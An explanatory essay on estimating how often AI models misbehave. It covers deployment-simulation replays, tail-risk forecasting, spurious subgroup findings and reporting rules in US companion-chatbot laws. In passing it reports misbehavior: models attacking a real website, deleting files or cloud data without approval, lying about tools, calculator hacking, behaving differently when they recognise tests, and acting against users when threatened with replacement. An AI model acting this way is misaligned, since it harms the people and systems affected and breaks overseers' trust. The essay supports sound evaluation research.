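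Public collections of incidents show what can go wrong but not how often. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents. About 17% of the reports describe destructive actions, such as deleting files. This doesn't measure how often such actions occur in agentic tasks, and people are probably more likely to post about a deleted database than about an agent that ignored a formatting rule. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is also selective. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its evaluations to be cheating, but listed only the 18 most interesting incidents from those evaluations.

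Even a complete search can give a misleading rate if the denominator is too broad. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that found four cases of models reaching the open internet during evaluations. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected it. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

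Four cases in 481 million transcripts is fewer than one in 100 million. But all four came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, and most of the other transcripts probably had nothing to do with such tests. To estimate how often Claude attacks real systems when it has been asked to attack simulated targets and accidentally has internet access, Anthropic would have to divide by the number of runs that met those conditions. That number could be small enough to make the rate high.

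## Can tests before release measure both kinds of rate?

Tests before release can measure both kinds of rate, but rarely with the same sample. A random sample of real conversations gives an estimate of the overall rate but contains few examples of any rare condition. A targeted test has enough examples to estimate a conditional rate, but it doesn't show how often the condition arises in use.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes both kinds of rate for harassment. On prompts OpenAI chose for their difficulty, GPT-5.5 wrote disallowed replies 17.8% of the time. In a sample meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the estimated rate was 0.056%. The first rate is over 300 times the second.

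Dividing one rate by the other (0.056% ÷ 17.8% ≈ 0.3%) does not give the share of traffic made up of difficult prompts. It would do so only if the difficult prompts were a random sample of some definite kind of message and the model never failed on any other kind. OpenAI built the test around cases where its existing models had fallen short, so the prompts don't represent a clearly defined kind of message whose prevalence could be counted. Anthropic's replays of difficult mental-health conversations have the same limitation.

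### Replaying recent traffic with the new model

To estimate overall rates before release, Williams and colleagues developed a kind of replay test that they call deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest, including the old model's reply.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
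3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Grade every reply for each known kind of misbehavior, using fixed instructions. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real traffic with the same instructions and compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four successive models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). They tracked 20 behaviors, of which 11 were kinds of disallowed content and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty.

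A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Chat replays mostly avoided this problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional tests. But in replays of coding work, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

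### How accurate were the forecasts?

The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts were much further off. The table shows six of the 20 behaviors, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
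|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Its estimate for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, and it missed a large rise in replies that encouraged emotional reliance. For delusions, the gap between 3.1 and 5.2 per 100,000 could be due to chance, because the lower rate is only about six failures in 200,000 replies.

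To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation's setup rather than from outdated conversations. The setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the simulation used different software from ChatGPT, and they have since fixed it.

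A developer could also forecast from a model's scores on difficult prompts. Williams and colleagues compared this method with the simulation on 27 changes in the rate of disallowed content from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 20 changes, and the difficult prompts 16. Of the 13 changes that were at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted 12 correctly and the difficult prompts seven.

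A targeted test can miss a change, as happened with extremism. None of the four models failed any of the difficult extremism prompts, yet the rate in real traffic rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted a rise, but only to 1.3.

The simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one, was harder to beat. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better. Those 11 included 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This is encouraging because large changes matter most, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much, so can't use this result to decide which forecasts to trust.

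The researchers finalized their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the model's real traffic, but they had improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 was released. They also corrected mistakes in the comparison figures after seeing the results. The test was therefore fairly strict, though the forecasts were not pure predictions.

### Replaying agents

Agents are harder to replay because an unreleased model repeating a task on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tool outputs. To make the outputs realistic, they gave the simulating model the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool outputs and read-only access to some services.

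They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. A separate model then saw a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI has since used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from its customers', so the comparison between the models is more useful than either rate.

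The sample is large enough for that comparison but too small to measure most conditional rates. If 1% of the tasks were unusually long, there would be about 542 of them. Even if Astra misbehaved ten times as often in those tasks as on average, the monitor would flag only three or four of them.

### Replaying public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI don't have its traffic. Williams and colleagues tested whether public conversations could replace it by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users had received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to share their chats. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave less, while guessing would be right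 in 50%.

WildChat is less useful for the conditions where high rates seem most likely. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviors connected with agentic work than for the others. About 67% of their sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so there were few long ones to replay.

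### Too few cases of a rare condition

The number of failures that a random sample contains depends on both kinds of rate:

expected failures = sample size × prevalence of the condition × conditional rate

Suppose a condition arises in 0.01% of conversations, and the model fails in 5% of those. A sample of 1.3 million conversations would include 130 cases of the condition and six or seven failures. With six failures, the estimated failure rate would be 4.6%, but the 95% range would run from about 2% to 10%.

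A sample with no failures wouldn't show that the model is safe under that condition. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

If a developer tests 130 cases and finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 2.3%. The developer could rule out a rate of 5% but not one of 2%.

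Even this is optimistic, because the 1.3 million conversations came from four models. Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's rates by replaying conversations from GPT-5.2, and they had only about 200,000 of those. In a sample of that size, we would expect about 20 cases of the condition and one failure. There would be a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no failures, in which case the upper limit on the conditional rate would be 14%.

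OpenAI gives a similar limit for the method. It doesn't expect the simulation to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A 5% failure rate in 0.01% of traffic amounts to exactly one failure per 200,000 messages overall.

Some conditions of interest are more common. Williams and colleagues sampled messages rather than whole conversations, so a conversation with 200 turns had 40 times as many chances to be selected as one with 5. If 1% of conversations have 200 turns and the rest have 5, the long ones contain 29% of all turns. A sample of 200,000 messages would then include more than 50,000 from long conversations, which is enough to compare failure rates early and late in a conversation.

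But Williams and colleagues report rates by behavior, model and week, not by conversation length or type of user. Outsiders can't work out the missing rates from other published figures. For example, GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies, and OpenAI had estimated in 2025 that 10 of every 100,000 messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Dividing the first figure by the second doesn't give a reliable failure rate for such messages, because the figures cover different periods and groups of users and use different definitions. The result is about half, but the true rate could be far from that.

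### Oversampling and reweighting

A developer can get a better conditional rate from the same number of replays by including more cases of the rare condition, then correcting for this when it calculates the overall rate. Suppose it has 10 million recent conversations, and a classifier flags 1,000 of them (0.01%) as involving a user with delusions. The developer replays all 1,000 and a random 99,000 of the others, grading one reply in each:

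| Kind of conversation | Share of traffic | Replayed | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User with delusions | 0.01% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| All others | 99.99% | 99,000 | 99 | 0.1% |

The 95% range for the conditional rate is now about 3.8% to 6.5%. An ordinary random sample of 100,000 would have included only about ten of these users.

The raw failure rate in the sample is 0.149% (149 ÷ 100,000), which is too high because users with delusions make up 1% of the sample and only 0.01% of traffic. Reweighting gives each group its real share:

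overall rate = (0.01% × 5%) + (99.99% × 0.1%) = 0.1005%

The developer gets both kinds of rate from one set of replays. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for future versions of their method.

This sampling method depends on a good classifier. If the classifier missed another 1,000 users with delusions, the random part of the sample would include only about ten of them. The model might fail these users more often because their signs of delusion are subtler, but ten cases would be too few to show it.

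Reweighting can also help when the bad reply is what's rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made altered versions of open-weight models that were more likely to write harmful replies. They then weighted each reply:

weight = probability of the reply from the original model ÷ its probability from the altered model

One method estimates a model's failure rate by sampling replies from an altered version of the model and correcting for how much the alteration changed each reply's probability. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as one hundredth of a failure. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling using a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. It needs access to the model's internal activations, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial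 models.

Angell and colleagues also showed that testing each request only once can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

### What replay misses

In a replay, an older model wrote the earlier replies, so the test can't show how the new model would have changed the conversation. Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of encouraging a delusion on each turn until it first does so, and a 50% chance on every later turn. If the old model never encouraged delusions, the failure rate in a replay of its conversations would be 2% on every turn. In real use, about 32% of conversations would have had a failure before turn 20 (1 − 0.98¹⁹), and the failure rate on that turn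 would be about 17%.

The opposite error is also possible. If the old model often encouraged delusions, its conversations could lead a better model into failures it would have avoided on its own.

Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments that simulated several turns. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic, which also included its earlier replies, the rates were within a factor of about 2.5 of those from GPT-5.2's conversations. Using another model's earlier replies therefore seems to have a modest effect on overall rates when the models are similar. The effect could still be large in the small share of conversations where one bad reply leads to another.

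Tests with simulated users can fill part of this gap, because the user responds to what the new model writes. OpenAI runs such tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and grades every reply. But it makes the simulated users adversarial, so the failure rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

Old conversations also can't include new kinds of use. A new tool can change what people ask for, and a more capable model may attract harder tasks, as with the OpenAI model whose failures appeared only in very long runs. Usage changes even without a new model. For the typical behavior that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more from week to week with one model than between successive models, though some of that variation may have come from updates to the system prompt. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent traffic, which would help with gradual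 changes but not with a feature that nobody has used yet.

### Forecasting failures that the test didn't contain

Jones and colleagues used their estimates of each query's chance of drawing a harmful reply to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. From the ten riskiest queries in a test, their method predicts how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set. The forecast assumes this relationship:

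−ln p(n) = C × n^(−k)

Here one query in n has at least a probability p(n) of drawing a harmful reply, ln is the natural logarithm, and C and k are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln p(n) shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of drawing a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Then −ln p(n) falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more drops of a third give 3.1 and 2.0, so the forecast is that one query in 10,000 has at least about a 5% chance, and one in 100,000 has at least about a 13% chance.

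Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the worst query on these subjects, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. A tenfold error is large, but testing without forecasting often produces no failures and no estimate.

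The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined test sets that lack a rare, risky kind of query. The forecast can then be far too low, because the other queries may reveal little about the missing kind. The forecasts can also fail on real prompts. For all eleven models tested, the method underestimated the highest chance that a WildChat prompt marked as toxic would get a reply beginning with an offensive word.

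Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their riskiest behavior is easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the chance of a rare failure in stages instead of extrapolating. If 10% of prompts produce a somewhat bad result, 10% of those produce a worse one, and 10% of those produce a severe one, the chance of a severe result is 0.1% (10% × 10% × 10%). At each stage, the method creates new prompts similar to the worst ones so far. It needed as few as 200 replies and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their internals.

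The failures in that study were excessively long or repetitive replies, and the prompts came from an artificial distribution. Eshra and colleagues caution that the probabilities don't estimate how often the failures occur in real use. To apply the method to people in crisis, a developer would first need a realistic distribution of the messages those people write.

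## When does a high conditional rate show a systematic tendency?

A high conditional rate shows a systematic tendency if people can recognize the condition before the failure happens and the rate stays high in new cases. Otherwise, the rate may only describe failures that have already occurred.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, define a model's propensities as its systematic tendencies to behave in particular ways. They object to tests that reduce a tendency to one score, because the score depends on the mix of situations in the test. They estimated tendencies such as risk aversion from one set of tasks, and the estimates predicted how models behaved on others. Claims about misbehavior should meet the same standard, so anyone who says that a model has a tendency to misbehave should be able to predict its behavior in cases that nobody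 has graded yet.

### From a rate to a tendency

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model often misbehaves under condition C.
2. C is a kind of use, such as long conversations, and not a description of the failures themselves.
3. The high rate repeats in new cases of C.
4. The model therefore has a tendency to misbehave under C, which the overall rate conceals.

The first premise requires comparing the conditional rate with the rate elsewhere. If a model fails in 5% of long conversations and 5% of all others, its failures are unrelated to length. A conditional rate of 0.5% could be stronger evidence of a systematic tendency if the rate elsewhere is 0.005%. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026), an AISI study, compares odds (failures per non-failure) instead of percentage points. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points,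 but the odds increase about fivefold in the first case and by only 17% in the second.

A systematic tendency here means that failures will probably recur when C does. It doesn't mean that the model has a motive or that C causes the failures, since C may only accompany the real cause. For example, failures may be common in long conversations because those conversations more often involve distress.

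### Descriptions that fit only the failures

Any failure has a high conditional rate if we describe its circumstances narrowly enough. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to stop taking lithium, and the user is a retired teacher who had just asked about tomatoes. The failure rate among conversations about lithium with users who fit this description may be 100%, because there has been only one such conversation.

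A description as narrow as "retired teachers who ask about tomatoes and lithium" leaves almost no data. With one failure in one case, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The second and third premises exclude such a finding unless more cases fit the description.

If the condition already includes the outcome, a high conditional rate doesn't show a systematic tendency, even with more data. For example, the failure rate among "conversations that harmed the user" is high almost by definition. The problem can be harder to see with a condition such as "conversations of over 100 turns". The share of replies after turn 100 that are bad is a sound conditional rate, because by then the conversation is known to meet the condition. But the share of long conversations with a bad reply *anywhere* also includes failures from the first few turns, when nobody could have known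 that the conversation would be long, and those failures may have made it long.

### How a search finds high rates by chance

Suppose a model fails in exactly 5% of conversations of every kind. An analyst who doesn't know this checks 200 groups of 20 conversations each. That isn't an unusual number, because 20 yes-or-no features, taken singly and in pairs, give 210 groups. The chance that a group has at least four failures is:

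1 − [chance of 0, 1, 2 or 3 failures in 20] = 1 − (0.358 + 0.377 + 0.189 + 0.060) ≈ 1.6%

On average, about three of the 200 groups (200 × 1.6%) will have a failure rate of 20% or more, which is at least four times the true rate. If the groups don't overlap, the analyst has a 96% chance of finding at least one such group. In 20 new conversations from any one of those groups, the chance of four or more failures would again be only 1.6%.

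The analyst could demand stronger evidence. A common correction divides the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by the number of groups, so a group here would need at least seven failures in 20. This excludes nearly all the false findings, but it would also miss a group with a true rate of 20% about 91% of the time. A better approach is usually to treat the search results as tentative and collect many more cases from the few groups that look worst.

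In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) distinguish failure cases, which are single examples, from failure modes, which are patterns that link inputs to failures. The researchers measured how often AI agents report false patterns. The agents looked for harmless patterns in other models, such as longer recipes in French than in English, and the researchers tested each reported pattern on 100 new queries. When the agents relied on their own judgment, an estimated 40% to 95% of the patterns they reported were false. A statistical test on new queries cut this to around the researchers' 10% target, but it also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

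Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, found a similar problem with wrong answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 51% of 115 questions about long documents wrong. An automated search found a group of questions, defined by three features, with an error rate of 93%. But when the researchers tested 41 features individually, none passed the first check against chance. In a separate analysis, one feature was associated with a 36-point difference in error rates in the half of the data used for the search, but a 5-point difference in the other half.

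That doesn't show that the errors were random. In simulations with samples of this size, the procedure confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 4% of the time. It reached about 80% only when the difference was 46 or 47 points. A developer who reports that "no group had a significantly higher failure rate" should therefore also publish how large a difference the test could have detected.

### Tests built to produce failures

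Developers often choose test cases because models fail them, as OpenAI did for its mental-health tests. The resulting high failure rates could reflect this selection more than any condition the cases share.

Järviniemi and colleagues faced this problem when they built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could act against people's wishes, for example by hiding a message from the chief executive. The first versions typically produced no misbehavior, so the researchers changed them until some appeared. They warn that this can lead to regression to the mean, as in DelusionEval. If researchers keep adjusting a scenario until a model threatened with replacement misbehaves, misbehavior will probably fall when they remove the threat, even if the threat had no effect.

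To reduce this bias, they tested their changes on random combinations of 12 factors, such as threats to the model and conflicts between its goals and people's. They then varied the factors independently across 23 models. Giving the model a goal or a conflict raised the rate of misbehavior in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. That consistency is better evidence of a tendency than a high rate in one scenario, which might show only that researchers can get a model to do almost anything with enough effort. The scenarios were still designed to produce misbehavior, so the absolute rates don't apply to ordinary use.

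A reliable experimental effect can still be mislabeled. In one scenario, a user asked the model to send an email opposing a purchase, and not sending it counted as misbehavior. Recent Claude models almost always sent the email unless there was a conflict of goals. In the transcripts with a conflict, they often held off to ask the user for clarification. The conflict did change their behavior, but "defies users when goals conflict" may be a poor description of the change.

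A tendency that appears only in some contexts can still be a fact about the model, just as a glass is fragile although it breaks only when hit. A critic could attribute the tendency to the context instead, and cite *EigenBench* (2025), which combined five models with five personas and found that the persona explained 79% of the variation in value alignment scores and the model 21%. Those shares depend on the choice of personas, since five similar ones would have explained much less. Comparing several models under the same condition shows how much the choice of model matters.

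### Which condition describes this user?

Several different conditional rates can apply to the same person, even when each is well tested. Suppose a model fails in 5% of long conversations and 0.2% of conversations about cooking. Both rates apply to someone who has discussed cooking for 150 turns, and if nobody has measured long cooking conversations, neither is clearly the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

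*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with a rodeo where 990 of 1,000 spectators got in without paying. Only one of the ten boy scouts there didn't pay, and only one of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only spectator who is both a scout and a Canadian. The probability that he didn't pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether we treat him as a spectator, a scout or a Canadian.

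The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group with reliable statistics, but that doesn't help in Alfred's case, because neither the scouts nor the Canadians are a subgroup of the other. Wesley Salmon set a stricter standard, requiring a group whose rate would stay the same however one divided it further. Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can verify that a group meets this standard with a finite amount of data.

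In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the problem affects every account of probability that is informative enough to guide decisions. Hájek's partial solution is to treat conditional probability as basic. On this view, a model's failure rate is always relative to some condition, and even the overall rate is conditional on a particular mix of traffic. This removes the puzzle of which rate is the "true" one, but Hájek concedes that the practical problem remains, so the cook still doesn't know which rate to rely on.

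A developer with millions of conversations can test conflicting forecasts. If one forecast gives every long conversation a 5% risk and another gives every cooking conversation a 0.2% risk, they differ on long cooking conversations. The developer can grade 2,000 of those. Six failures (0.3%) would refute the first forecast for this group, which predicted 100. Roth and Tolbert show that when two forecasts differ substantially for many people, data from the cases where they differ can always prove at least one of them wrong. Differences about a single person, or about a group too small to sample, can remain unresolved.

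### Five checks, and two findings to try them on

In one hypothetical case, a team predicts before collecting data that a model will abandon correct medical advice more often the more a user objects. In another, a team searches 200 groups of conversations after a complaint and finds flattery in 4 of 20 (20%) late-night conversations about gardening, compared with 5% of all conversations.

| Check | Objections to medical advice | Late-night gardening |
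|---|---|---|
| Did the team name the condition in advance? | Yes | No, it came from a search of 200 groups |
| Can people recognize it before the failure? | Yes, by counting earlier objections | Yes, from the subject and the time |
| Does the rate rise with the strength of the condition? | Yes: 2% with no objections, 6% after one, 15% after three | No, it is no higher at 3 a.m. than at 10 p.m. |
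| Does it hold on fresh data? | Yes: 14% of 1,000 new conversations with three objections | No: 5% of 400 new conversations |
| Does an experiment change it? | Yes, neutral messages in place of the objections cut the rate to 3% | No, changing the subject and the time makes no difference |

The first finding supports a claim about the model's tendencies. The second is what we would expect from chance, although it passes one check.

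Fresh data matters most, because a team that finds a pattern by accident, or because of an incident, can make up for not having predicted it by testing it on enough new cases. Those cases should come from more than one source, since Madras and colleagues warn that a pattern may hold only for prompts written in a particular way. The experiment is most useful to someone who wants to fix the problem, because it can show whether changing the condition would help.

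The strength check is the easiest to misuse. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for finding errors in vision models, keeps a suspected pattern only if errors become more likely the better a case fits the description. That rule could reject a real tendency that appears suddenly at some threshold, or one in which both extremes cause failures, as when a model gives in to very forceful users and patronizes very hesitant ones.

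### Which rate for which decision?

The strongest argument for the overall rate is that it measures total harm. Multiplying it by the number of conversations gives the number of failures, which no single conditional rate can do. It is also a good way to compare releases if it is measured on a fixed mix of traffic. A developer that tracks 50 conditional rates could publish only the ten that improved, while a single figure chosen in advance leaves less room for selection.

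But the total doesn't show which users the failures affect. A person deciding whether to discuss a crisis with a chatbot needs the failure rate for people in a crisis, or for the closest group with enough data. The overall rate would mislead them because it comes mostly from conversations unlike theirs.

An engineer needs the conditional rate to find the problem and the prevalence to decide what to fix first. Suppose one condition covers 0.01% of conversations and has a 50% failure rate, while another covers 10% and has a 0.2% rate. Per million conversations, the first produces 50 failures and the second 200. Fixing the second would prevent four times as many failures, but people in the first condition are 250 times as likely to experience one. If the failures in the first involve suicide and those in the second involve flattery about a cover letter, the engineer should probably start with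 the first.

Regulators have reason to ask for both overall and conditional rates. The overall rate helps them estimate a product's total harm, and conditional rates show whether a small group faces a risk that regulators would not accept for everyone. To compare companies, regulators also need them to define failure and each condition in the same way.

Readers can calculate both rates from four counts: all cases, cases under the condition, all failures, and failures under the condition. If the developer oversampled the condition, readers also need to know the condition's real share of traffic.

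The counts are hard to interpret without the unit, the definitions, the sampling method, the model version, the dates and the grader's error rates. Developers should also disclose how many conditions they examined. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a high rate came from a planned measurement or was the highest among 200 conditions.

### What US state laws will require

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to detect when users mention suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer them to help.

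The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to report each year, starting on July 1, 2027, how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and to describe their protocols for suicidal thoughts. It doesn't require them to report a conditional failure rate. Operators must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts among users, but the law limits the report to the listed items, which don't include the results of those measurements.

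A count of referrals has no denominator, so it doesn't show what share of cases an operator missed. Suppose two operators each report 10,000 referrals. The first operator's users expressed suicidal thoughts 10,100 times, and the second's 20,000 times. If every referral was warranted, the first operator missed about 1% of cases and the second missed half. An operator could also raise its count by sending referrals to people who don't need them.

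An earlier draft went further, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. It would have required operators to undergo regular outside audits and to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user expressed them or the chatbot prompted them. Those figures would have shown how common such conversations were, and perhaps how often chatbots committed the very serious failure of prompting suicidal thoughts. They wouldn't have shown how often chatbots replied badly to users who were already suicidal.

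Other states have adopted the same count. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to publish the number of referrals and the details of their protocols each year. Washington also requires operators to publish online instead of reporting to a state agency, according to the law firm Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. The Hawaii State Legislature's *S.B. No. 3001* (2026) requires annual reports that include the number of referrals, starting on January 1, 2028. None of these four reporting duties has started yet.

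To calculate a conditional failure rate, a regulator would also need to know how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and to have independent grades for a random sample of the replies. The sample would have to include conversations that the operator's detector had not flagged, because a user whose distress goes unnoticed gets no referral and doesn't appear in the count.
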